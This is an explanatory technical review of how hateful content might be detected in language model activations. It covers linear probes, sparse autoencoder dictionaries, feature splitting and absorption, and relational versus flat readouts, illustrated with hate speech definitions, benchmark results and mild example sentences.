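# Relational and flat representations of concepts in language model activations

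## Concepts in activations, and what "flat" and "relational" mean

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks such as language models. One of its basic tasks is to detect a concept from the numbers a model computes while processing text, for example whether the text is in French, mentions a bridge or insults someone. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a 20-token post yields 720 activations. Each activation depends on the token and the text before it, so it can carry information about the token's context.

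To read a concept from an activation, researchers first break the activation into features, components that ideally each stand for something recognizable. A flat representation of the concept uses one feature or a weighted sum of several. A relational representation sets conditions over several features, so that the effect of one depends on the others.

Hateful content is a good test of the difference, because the same word can be hateful in one sentence and harmless in another. Let X stand for a slur:

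- "Get off our bus, you X."
- "Today's history lesson is about how newspapers used the word 'X'."

The speaker of the first sentence uses the slur, and the teacher in the second only mentions it. Hate speech detectors often miss this distinction. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that they misclassify counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) because people who object to a slur sometimes repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) treats such errors as harmful in themselves, since platforms rely on automatic systems to moderate content. The errors may also be rare. The first paper deleted quoted passages from counterspeech and replaced common slurs with the word "person", and the overall pattern of toxicity scores stayed the same. A detector can therefore do well on average and still misclassify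 the teacher's sentence.

### Directions and linear probes

Most methods for reading concepts assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is a direction (a vector of length 1) that stands for one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept on this token. Most of the strengths are zero. If the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, the dot product of x with one of them (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is roughly the strength of that concept.

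In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. The strong version fails because there are counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in a counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, one location in it, one concept and one dataset.

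A case from their survey shows that reading a concept from activations can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small model on move records from the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear readouts were right 62% to 75% of the time when the researchers defined the pieces as black or white, and 99% of the time when they defined them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The activations had represented the board all along, but by owner relative to the player to move, rather than by color. Someone who fails to find "hate" in a model may likewise have defined it in a way that doesn't match the activations.

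The readout in that experiment was a linear probe, a classifier trained on labeled activations. Training sets a weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (0.5, −1, 2) with an offset of −2. Multiplying each number by its weight, then adding the products and the offset, gives a score of 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the concept as present.

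Plain accuracy is a poor measure for such a classifier when the concept is rare. Balanced accuracy, in the definition that scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.balanced accuracy score* gives, is the average of the recall on each class. With two classes, that means the share of positives caught and the share of negatives passed, averaged. Take 1,000 posts of which 50 are hateful:

- A detector that flags nothing: accuracy 95%, balanced accuracy (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%.
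- A detector that catches 40 of the 50 and passes 855 of the other 950: accuracy 89.5%, balanced accuracy (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.

Accuracy ranks the useless detector first. Balanced accuracy puts it at 50%, the level of chance.

Even balanced accuracy depends heavily on which negatives are in the test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. If all the negatives in a test were of this difficult kind, like the history lesson, these probes would score only 79% to 85.5% even if they caught every harmful request. They might score almost perfectly if the negatives were about cooking or train times.

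A successful probe shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activation. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its output. Lee and colleagues point out that testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A probe finds a concept that somebody has already thought of and labeled. A catalog of all the directions in a model, made without labels, would be useful but is hard to build. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that.

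In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. They called this superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, which means that when one concept is present, others seem slightly present too.

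Overlapping directions can store more concepts than there are dimensions, with little error if the concepts rarely occur together. For example, three concepts can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. An operation called ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its true strength. Elhage and colleagues observed a similar tradeoff in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks stored additional features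 in overlapping directions.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found evidence that the overlap between related features is meaningful rather than just noise, at least for a fairly small set of concepts with human ratings. For example, the directions for slurs and for insults in general might point partly the same way because the two concepts have something in common.

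The usual tool for recovering the catalog is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Ex + b), in which most entries are zero. This list is the sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code, x̂ = Df + c. Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. A feature is one entry of that dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each token. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

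loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features, none of which would need to mean anything. Training also has to control the length of the columns of D. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and scaling up the columns to compensate.

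Newer designs change how the code becomes sparse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets the feature to zero below it. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps only the strongest 50 or 100 features on each token. Its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features, 16 for every number in the activation.

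In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. Some of the features the team found respond to overt slurs, which is encouraging for detecting hateful content, but the team warns against reading too much into the existence of such features.

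A dictionary of this size seems to be weaker evidence of superposition than *Representational Capacity* (2026) suggests. The paper takes it as direct evidence because the model has far fewer dimensions than features, but the number of features depends partly on the method used to find them. Templeton and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary in advance, and 65% of its features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. That still leaves around 12 million features, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows mathematically that widening a dictionary makes it divide the same data into finer categories.

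SAEs also lose information. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the sparse code may miss up to 35%. If the difference between the bus and the history lesson is in the missing part, a method that reads only the code can't recover it.

### From sparse code to concept

Here, a concept representation consists of a threshold and a function that assigns a score to a token's sparse code. The concept counts as present if the score reaches the threshold. The threshold matters because weak activity is often ambiguous. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is strongly active on references to the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

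*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms the function can take: the strength of one feature, a weighted sum of several features, or a set of conditions on several features. The first two are flat and the third is relational. The conditions are usually written as a decision tree, a sequence of threshold tests on features that ends in a probability or a yes or no.

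Suppose a dictionary has a feature for slurs and a feature for teaching. At the slur, these features might have strengths of 4 and 0 in the bus sentence, and 4 and 3 in the history lesson. The slur feature alone cannot separate the sentences because its strength is 4 in both. A weighted sum, slur minus teaching, gives 4 and 1, so a threshold of 2 separates them. The condition "slur above 1, and teaching not above 1" also separates them. This pair therefore does not show that a relational representation is needed, since a weighted sum with one negative weight is enough. The two readouts give different results for a lesson where the slur feature is unusually strong, say 9 against a teaching strength of 3. The weighted sum is 6, so the detector flags the lesson. Under the condition, the lesson passes however strong the slur feature is, because the teaching feature is above 1.

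A rule can be flat even when it is worded as a logical condition over several features. *Qwen-Scope* includes a toxicity classifier that flags a text if any of a few selected features is active on any token. On English text, it scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier is flat because feature strengths are never negative, so at least one feature is active exactly when the sum of the strengths is above zero.

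A flat representation also differs slightly from a linear probe. Both compute weighted sums, but the probe uses the raw activation, while the flat representation uses the encoder's features, many of which the encoder has set to zero.

### Three meanings of "relational"

The word "relational" also appears in work on two other subjects, and readers can easily apply a result about one subject to another by mistake.

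So far, "relational" has described the readout, in which a person or a training algorithm imposes conditions on the features after the SAE has produced them. If a decision tree beats a weighted sum at finding hateful posts, the labels depend on some combination of features that the sum did not capture, but the language model may not combine them that way. The result may also depend on the SAE's dictionary. A larger dictionary could contain a single feature for slurs aimed at the listener, leaving no combination for the tree to find.

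Other researchers study relations among the features of a dictionary. In a well-known example of feature splitting, a small SAE had a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had separate features for base64 digits and base64 letters. In a related pattern, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the activity of a general one, so a general slur feature could fail to activate on exactly those slurs that have their own feature. Dorrell argues that splitting and absorption follow from the SAE's objective when the data contain a hierarchy, regardless of what the language model does with that hierarchy. If so, a hierarchy among SAE features is weak evidence that the model organizes its concepts the same way, and it does not show that a decision tree would make a better detector.

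The remaining sense is role binding, which is whether the model's activations record which item fills which role, such as who attacks and who is attacked. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other. There is evidence that language models do better than this. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) approximated the activations of three language models on simple sentences by pairing each word with its grammatical role. But an SAE may not preserve the pairing, and a decision tree may not be able to use it. If an SAE gives "the gang attacked the refugees" and "the refugees attacked the gang" the same sparse code, any function of that code will give them the same score, including a decision tree with more conditions.

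## Splitting hateful content into parts that can be tested

Finding hateful content in activations takes labeled examples, and labeling them takes a definition. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* notes that international law has no universal one. Here are three working definitions:

- The United Nations counts communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, color, descent, gender or another identity factor.
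- Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads covers direct attacks on people, but not on concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics include race, national origin, religion, caste, disability, serious illness, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation.
- Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, count abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

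The three definitions agree on central cases but differ on borderline ones. "Immigrants are insects" presumably counts as hateful under all three. "Immigrants are stupid" counts under HateCheck's definition but apparently not under Meta's, because Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe tier of attacks and puts insults about intelligence in the lower tier.

Definitions also change. Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, and a law professor told The Intercept (2025) that drawing such lines "was always a political enterprise". Meta removed "I hate" and "I can't stand" from its list of banned expressions, but "I hate" followed by the name of a group is the first example of a hateful sentence in HateCheck. Meta still bans expressions of contempt in general terms, so it is unclear how it would treat that sentence today. A detector that perfectly reproduces older labels may therefore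 misclassify content under current policy.

Four parts recur in these definitions and their exceptions:

- a protected group
- an attack, such as an insult, a threat, a dehumanizing comparison or a call for exclusion
- a target, the person or group that the attack is aimed at
- the speaker's stance, meaning whether the speaker endorses the attack

The group and the target have to be separate parts. "My Danish neighbor is stupid" mentions a nationality and contains an insult, but the speaker may dislike the neighbor for reasons unrelated to nationality. All three definitions require that the attack happen because of the group, which is harder to check than whether a group and an attack are both present.

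Most of the exclusions concern stance. Meta allows people to repeat slurs or hateful statements in order to condemn them or report on them, to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, and in some cases to use them in satire. It doesn't list teaching, though the history lesson resembles reporting. It allows repeated and reclaimed slurs only where the speaker's intention is clear. The United Nations' definition has no such exceptions, so read literally, it might cover the teacher too.

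Methods that read concepts from activations often use fewer parts. Helff and colleagues sketch hate as slurs or demeaning stereotypes, excluding educational uses, and don't include a target. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule for racist output with three conditions: the model is creating content, the topic is ethnic or racial identity, and the model is either threatening someone or "spreading hate speech". The last condition contains much of the concept that the rule was supposed to break down.

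### Ten survey items on one scale

A project at the University of California, Berkeley, treats hate speech as a matter of degree. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and paid 11,143 people to rate them. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, list the ten items raters answered: sentiment, disrespect, insult, attacking or defending, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, and a direct question about whether the comment is hate speech. Each item has a few ordered answers.

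A statistical model then turns the answers into one score per comment. For two neighboring answers to an item, k − 1 and k, it assumes:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the comment's hate score, δ is the difficulty of the item (high for genocide, on which few comments get high ratings), α is the rater's reluctance to give hateful ratings, and τ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. For a comment with θ = 1, an item with δ = 0.5 and a step with τ = 0, a rater with α = 0 has log-odds of 0.5 and picks the more hateful of the two answers 62% of the time. A rater with a stricter standard for what counts as hateful, α = 1, has log-odds of −0.5 and picks that answer 38% of the time.

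This account is flat because, given the same raters and items, the score depends only on the total of the ratings, so a point for insult counts as much as a point for dehumanization. Kennedy and colleagues chose this deliberately and rejected related models in which ratings on some items rise more steeply with the score than ratings on others. However, in an earlier version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) explain that raters answered most of the scale items only if the comment mentioned an identity group.

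The raters also did some of the combining themselves. Someone who reads "It's hurtful to call people scum" will probably not rate it highly as an insult, because they take the speaker's stance into account. An SAE feature for insults might be active on "scum" whether the speaker is insulting someone or objecting to the insult. So even if summing human ratings works, that is weak evidence that summing features would.

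The scale was fairly precise, with a reliability of 94%. Kennedy and colleagues take this to mean that it can distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight they had proposed, which ran from support for a group to calls for genocide. The earlier version of the paper placed counter-speech at the least hateful end of the scale, beyond supportive speech. But its example of counter-speech scored −0.82, close to the neutral example at −0.50, while the supportive example scored −2.99. The current version swaps the two levels, possibly because of these results.

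Kennedy and colleagues then trained language models to predict the score from the text. Their best model predicted the ten ratings and then combined them, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.843 with the actual scores. Predicting the score directly gave 0.839, so predicting the ratings first made the result easier to explain without reducing accuracy. The "identity attack" score from Perspective, Google's moderation tool, had a correlation of 0.423.

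A sum may work well here partly because the items measure similar things. All of them correlate positively, and the correlation between violence and genocide is 0.93. Most of the items measure the attack's severity, and the survey records the target group separately. The scale is therefore better suited to ranking attacks by severity than to testing how attack, group and target are related.

### An intent and its slots

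*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) turns each rule that a moderator has to apply into an intent, such as dehumanization, with slots that words from the post must fill. "Immigrants are parasites" fills all three slots for dehumanization: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanizing comparison. "Artists are parasites" fills only two, because a profession is not a protected characteristic. A post is hateful if it fills every slot of at least one intent and does not fill a separate slot for the author's negative stance toward the hateful view. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" fills the stance slot, so it is not classified as hateful.

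The account is relational because a dehumanizing comparison counts as hateful only if it involves a protected characteristic. A weighted sum can still imitate a single rule of this kind if each part is either present or absent. It gives each required part one point, subtracts a point for negative stance, and flags the post if the total equals the number of required parts.

The full policy also bans support for hateful people and events, such as praise for Hitler. It cannot be implemented by a weighted sum of these four parts: a protected group, an insult, a hateful figure and praise. Insulting the group is hateful, and so is praising the figure, while praising the group and insulting the figure are harmless. Whatever the weights, the two hateful pairs have the same combined score as the two harmless pairs, because each set of two pairs uses all four parts once. If both hateful pairs reach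 the threshold, at least one harmless pair must reach it too.

To test the approach, Calabrese and colleagues built PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts that people had written to fool a hate speech classifier. Most of the harmless posts lack just one slot or are counter-speech. For each post, three annotators marked the words that fill each slot. They often chose different words, and for derogatory opinions their choices overlapped by only about 45% on average. However, an expert who reviewed half of the annotations approved more than 90% in nearly every category.

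Their model first predicts which slots a post fills, then generates the words for each slot. A fixed rule derives the intent. The model had an F1 of 75% at classifying posts as hateful or not, while RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier, had about 80% on the same dataset. So a relational definition doesn't guarantee a better detector. The lower score may be partly due to errors adding up across slots. A system that finds each of three slots 90% of the time, independently, finds all three only 73% of the time.

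Slots make errors easy to locate. In posts with several targets, the model often attached the hateful expression to the wrong one. It also made errors on counter-speech, because people often reject a hateful opinion by insulting whoever holds it, and the model classified that insult as a derogatory opinion. Only 40 posts in the dataset have a filled stance slot, so the model had few examples to learn from.

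### HateCheck and its contrast cases

HateCheck tests whether a hate speech detector responds to the right parts. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 tests. Eighteen cover forms of hate, such as threats or slurs. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups, so the same sentence appears with each group.

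In December 2020 and January 2021, the team tested two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained on a different hate speech dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (two versions) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | hateful | 60.4 / 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
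| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 39.5 / 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 / 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 / 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups, such as artists | harmless | 35.5 / 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |
| All hateful sentences | hateful | 75.5 / 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | harmless | 36.0 / 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

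SiftNinja does well on harmless sentences only because it flags almost nothing. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the last two rows, is 56% and 57% for the BERT versions, 69% for Perspective and 48% for SiftNinja. Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged nearly every sentence that denied a threat, as if it were flagging any sentence that mentions a group and contains a violent word.

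These failures don't show that the models were unable to represent stance. Röttger and colleagues point out that the training data could be the cause, since the two BERT versions have the same architecture and differ only in their data. Even training on the same data can produce classifiers that behave differently. Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa on PLEAD five times with different random starting points. Two of the classifiers had identical F1 scores, but one recognized 63% of HateCheck's positive statements about groups as harmless and the other only 23%.

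Passing HateCheck is weaker evidence about a detector than failing it, because a detector that handles every test sentence may still have weaknesses that the suite doesn't cover. The sentences average about nine words and come without any surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) tested ChatGPT with the multilingual version. The scores in the table are too old to show how current language models perform, but the contrasts remain useful because they follow from the definition of hate speech.

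### Describing a text with adjectives

The parts can also be impressions of the whole text. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) had social scientists list adjectives that describe hate and counter-speech, such as "derogatory" and "prejudiced". They asked the language model Llama 3.1 whether each adjective describes a text, and recorded the probability that the answer begins with "yes". A small classifier then predicts the text's label from these probabilities alone.

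The paper incidentally compares flat and relational readouts. The team fed the same adjective scores to several standard classifiers and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Across five datasets, logistic regression, which uses weighted sums, averaged 0.670. Two methods that combine many decision trees averaged 0.624 and 0.632, and neither beat logistic regression on any dataset. The team's own classifier is relational in one respect, because the weight of each adjective depends on the scores of all the others. It averaged 0.685, only 0.015 more than logistic regression.

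The result depends on which model scores the adjectives. With scores from the older Llama 2, at least one of the tree methods beat logistic regression on two of the five datasets. A plausible explanation is that Llama 3.1's scores already reflect the relations, which leaves less for a tree to find. To decide whether "derogatory" describes a post, the model has to consider who is speaking about whom, much like the human raters in Berkeley. SAE features may be much closer to single words and topics, so the result need not carry over to them.

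### When annotators disagree

Disagreements among the people who label examples affect every representation built from those examples. If 70% of raters consider a post hateful, even a perfect detector's label will differ from the judgment of the other 30%.

Kennedy and colleagues want each rater to be consistent, but they don't try to make raters agree with each other. Consistency lets the model estimate and subtract each person's strictness. This works for someone who is strict about everything, but not for someone who is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another, because a single number can't describe both habits. The corpus includes data on the raters' own identities, which researchers can use to look for such patterns.

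Calabrese and colleagues take the opposite view for moderation, where someone has to decide whether a post stays up. They want a policy detailed enough to leave little room for personal judgment. That makes labels more consistent, but it also means that whoever writes the policy decides the disputed cases for everyone.

Röttger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out humor, because the people they interviewed disagreed about it. They also removed sentences on which fewer than four of five annotators confirmed the intended label, along with others from the same templates. Agreement on HateCheck is therefore very high, but the suite contains few of the cases that people argue about. On a dataset with many such cases, a decision tree could beat a weighted sum by learning the habits of a particular group of annotators, without representing hate any better.

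### Eight test sentences

The sentences below vary the four parts but keep the wording mild. They use Danes because all three definitions protect national origin. The labels apply Meta's exceptions for condemning, reporting and self-reference.

Suppose a detector gives one point for a protected group and one for an attack, subtracts one if the speaker rejects, reports or reclaims the attack, and flags any sentence with two points. It labels the first seven sentences correctly and the last one incorrectly. The last sentence gets the same score as "Danes are stupid" because both contain a group and an attack that the speaker endorses. A decision tree with the same three inputs would also fail. To distinguish the two sentences, a detector needs an input that records who the target is.

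| Sentence | Protected group | Attack | Target | Speaker's stance | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danes are stupid." | yes | insult | Danes | endorses | yes |
| "No Danes allowed in here." | yes | exclusion | Danes | endorses | yes |
| "Dentists are stupid." | no | insult | dentists | endorses | no |
| "Danes are wonderful." | yes | none | none | no attack to endorse | no |
| "It's nonsense to say that Danes are stupid." | yes | insult | Danes | rejects | no |
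| "Today's lesson is about a poster that called Danes stupid." | yes | insult | Danes | reports | no |
| "We Danes are stupid and proud of it." | yes | insult | Danes | reclaims | no |
| "Danes are right that dentists are stupid." | yes | insult | dentists | endorses | no |

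## Choosing a dictionary: separate features or features linked in a hierarchy

The table of sentences about Danes has a column for "attack", which treats attack as a single input to a detector. An SAE dictionary may have no such feature, and may instead have separate features for slurs, threats and insults about intelligence. An ordinary dictionary is a list of directions, so it doesn't show that these features belong together. Whoever builds a detector has to find the relevant features and work out how they divide the concept.

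### How an insult feature can miss slurs

Feature splitting replaces a broad feature with narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as happened with base64. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines both by the set of activations on which each feature is active. In splitting, the narrow features' sets together cover the broad feature's set and barely overlap. In absorption, part of the narrower concept lies outside the broader feature's set.

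A small example shows why training can lead to absorption. Suppose every insult adds a direction u to the activation, and slurs also add a direction v at right angles to u, both of length 1. An ordinary insult then has the activation u, and a slur has u + v. Both of the following dictionaries rebuild these activations exactly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Code for an ordinary insult | Code for a slur | Total strength on a slur |
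|---|---|---|---|
| insult = u, slur = v | insult 1, slur 0 | insult 1, slur 1 | 2 |
| insult = u, slur = (u + v)/√2 | insult 1, slur 0 | insult 0, slur 1.41 | 1.41 |

SAE training penalizes total strength, so the dictionary in the second row has the lower loss. Its slur direction already includes the insult direction, so the insult feature isn't needed on a slur. The encoder can easily produce this code by giving the insult feature the weights u − v, which yield a strength of 1 on an ordinary insult and 0 on a slur. Training SAEs with a limit on the number of active features favors the same dictionary, because it represents a slur with one active feature instead of two.

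With the second dictionary, a detector that uses only the insult feature catches "You're an idiot" but misses "Get off our bus, you X." A rule that requires both an insult and a protected group also misses the second sentence. A weighted sum can catch it by giving two points for a slur, one for an insult and one for a protected group, and flagging any text with at least two points. But whoever chooses the weights has to know that the slur feature exists, and a large dictionary may have a different feature for each common slur. Looking at the insult feature doesn't help much, because people usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and those would all be insults.

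Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured both problems in Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their task was to identify a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. To detect splitting, they trained classifiers that could use only a few features and checked whether adding one more noticeably improved F1. A second feature made little difference for "N" but helped a lot for "L", so the dictionary had split "L". They measured absorption by how often the main features for a letter failed on words that begin with it. Dictionaries with more features, and those with fewer active at a time, had more absorption. The rate for insults could be quite different from the rate for first letters, but running a list of known slurs through the insult feature is an easy way to check.

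### Why training favors these gaps

Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal dictionary has to meet. In the example, the condition uses only the tokens on which the insult feature is inactive. For each one, the slur feature's strength is divided by its average strength over all tokens, and 1 is subtracted. The negative of the cosine between the two features' directions must lie between the lowest and highest results. If the slur feature is active only alongside the insult feature, its strength is zero on all of these tokens, so every result is −1. The cosine must then be 1, so both features have the same direction and are really one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a separate slur feature that is active only when the insult feature is.

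Features for mutually exclusive categories can meet the condition. Absorption creates such categories, for example by splitting insults into slurs and all other insults.

The condition describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on data generated from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features were active only when a parent feature was. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, but none merged a parent with its child either, which is what theory predicts in the two-feature case. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly using codes 10 to 28 times too dense. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

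This was a hard test for a basic SAE. About eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions, and the SAE lacked the refinements of newer designs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs that researchers use, so Dorrell's theory probably identifies a real pressure, even if training doesn't always reach the optimum. Dorrell also found that real SAEs meet the condition on their training data but increasingly fail it on more distant data. It therefore makes sense to look for gaps in hateful posts themselves, particularly if the dictionary comes from general web text.

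### No dictionary size is the right one

If small dictionaries are too coarse and large ones split concepts, a size in between might give the correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a complete list of features that could not be divided any further. They compared eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

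One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it one at a time from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary tested, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

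To see whether features could be divided, the team trained another SAE on the directions in a dictionary instead of on activations. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 smaller parts, using about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

The sparsity penalty could explain why dictionaries contain such combinations. Consider objects that have one of three colors and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one per color and one per shape, needs two active features for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one per combination, needs only one, which the penalty favors. Similarly, a larger dictionary could learn a single feature for slurs aimed at the listener, and a decision tree would then add less.

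The evidence that features can be divided is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The smaller parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random features, so a vague description could be enough to identify the right one. Leask and colleagues didn't study very large SAEs. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

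### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs contain several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named them after Russian nesting dolls. The dictionary has an order, and training requires the first m₁ features to rebuild the activation without any help from the rest, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

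loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features. In the insult example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the insult feature but not the slur feature. If the insult feature is inactive on slurs, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is ‖u + v‖² = 2. If the insult feature stays active, the error is ‖v‖² = 1. Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, where λ is the weight of that penalty, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

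The general features at the front are active much more often than the rest. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 24,576 features for *Tree SAE*. Its first 1,536 features made up 6% of the dictionary but about 65% of the features active on an average token. They also found less splitting and absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs are also among the best designs for detecting a concept from a few features and for removing a chosen concept, but retraining one may not produce the same useful features.

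The order of the features shows roughly how general each one is. It doesn't show which later features are special cases of which earlier ones, so the designer still has to work out, for example, that slurs belong under insults.

### Dictionaries that learn parents and children

Two designs from 2026 learn these links during training. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each feature can have one parent in the next smaller SAE. The loss adds a term for the links to the usual loss of each SAE:

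loss = sum of the four SAE losses + 0.01 × sum over parents of ‖p − (c₁ + c₂ + …)‖²

Here p is the parent's contribution to the reconstruction, meaning its direction times its strength, and each c is one child's contribution. The extra term is small when the children's contributions add up to their parent's. Training also randomly replaces parents' contributions with those of their children, at a rate of 5%, so that the two become interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, each feature switches to the parent whose encoder weights are most similar to its own. The 20% of features with the weakest matches have no parent.

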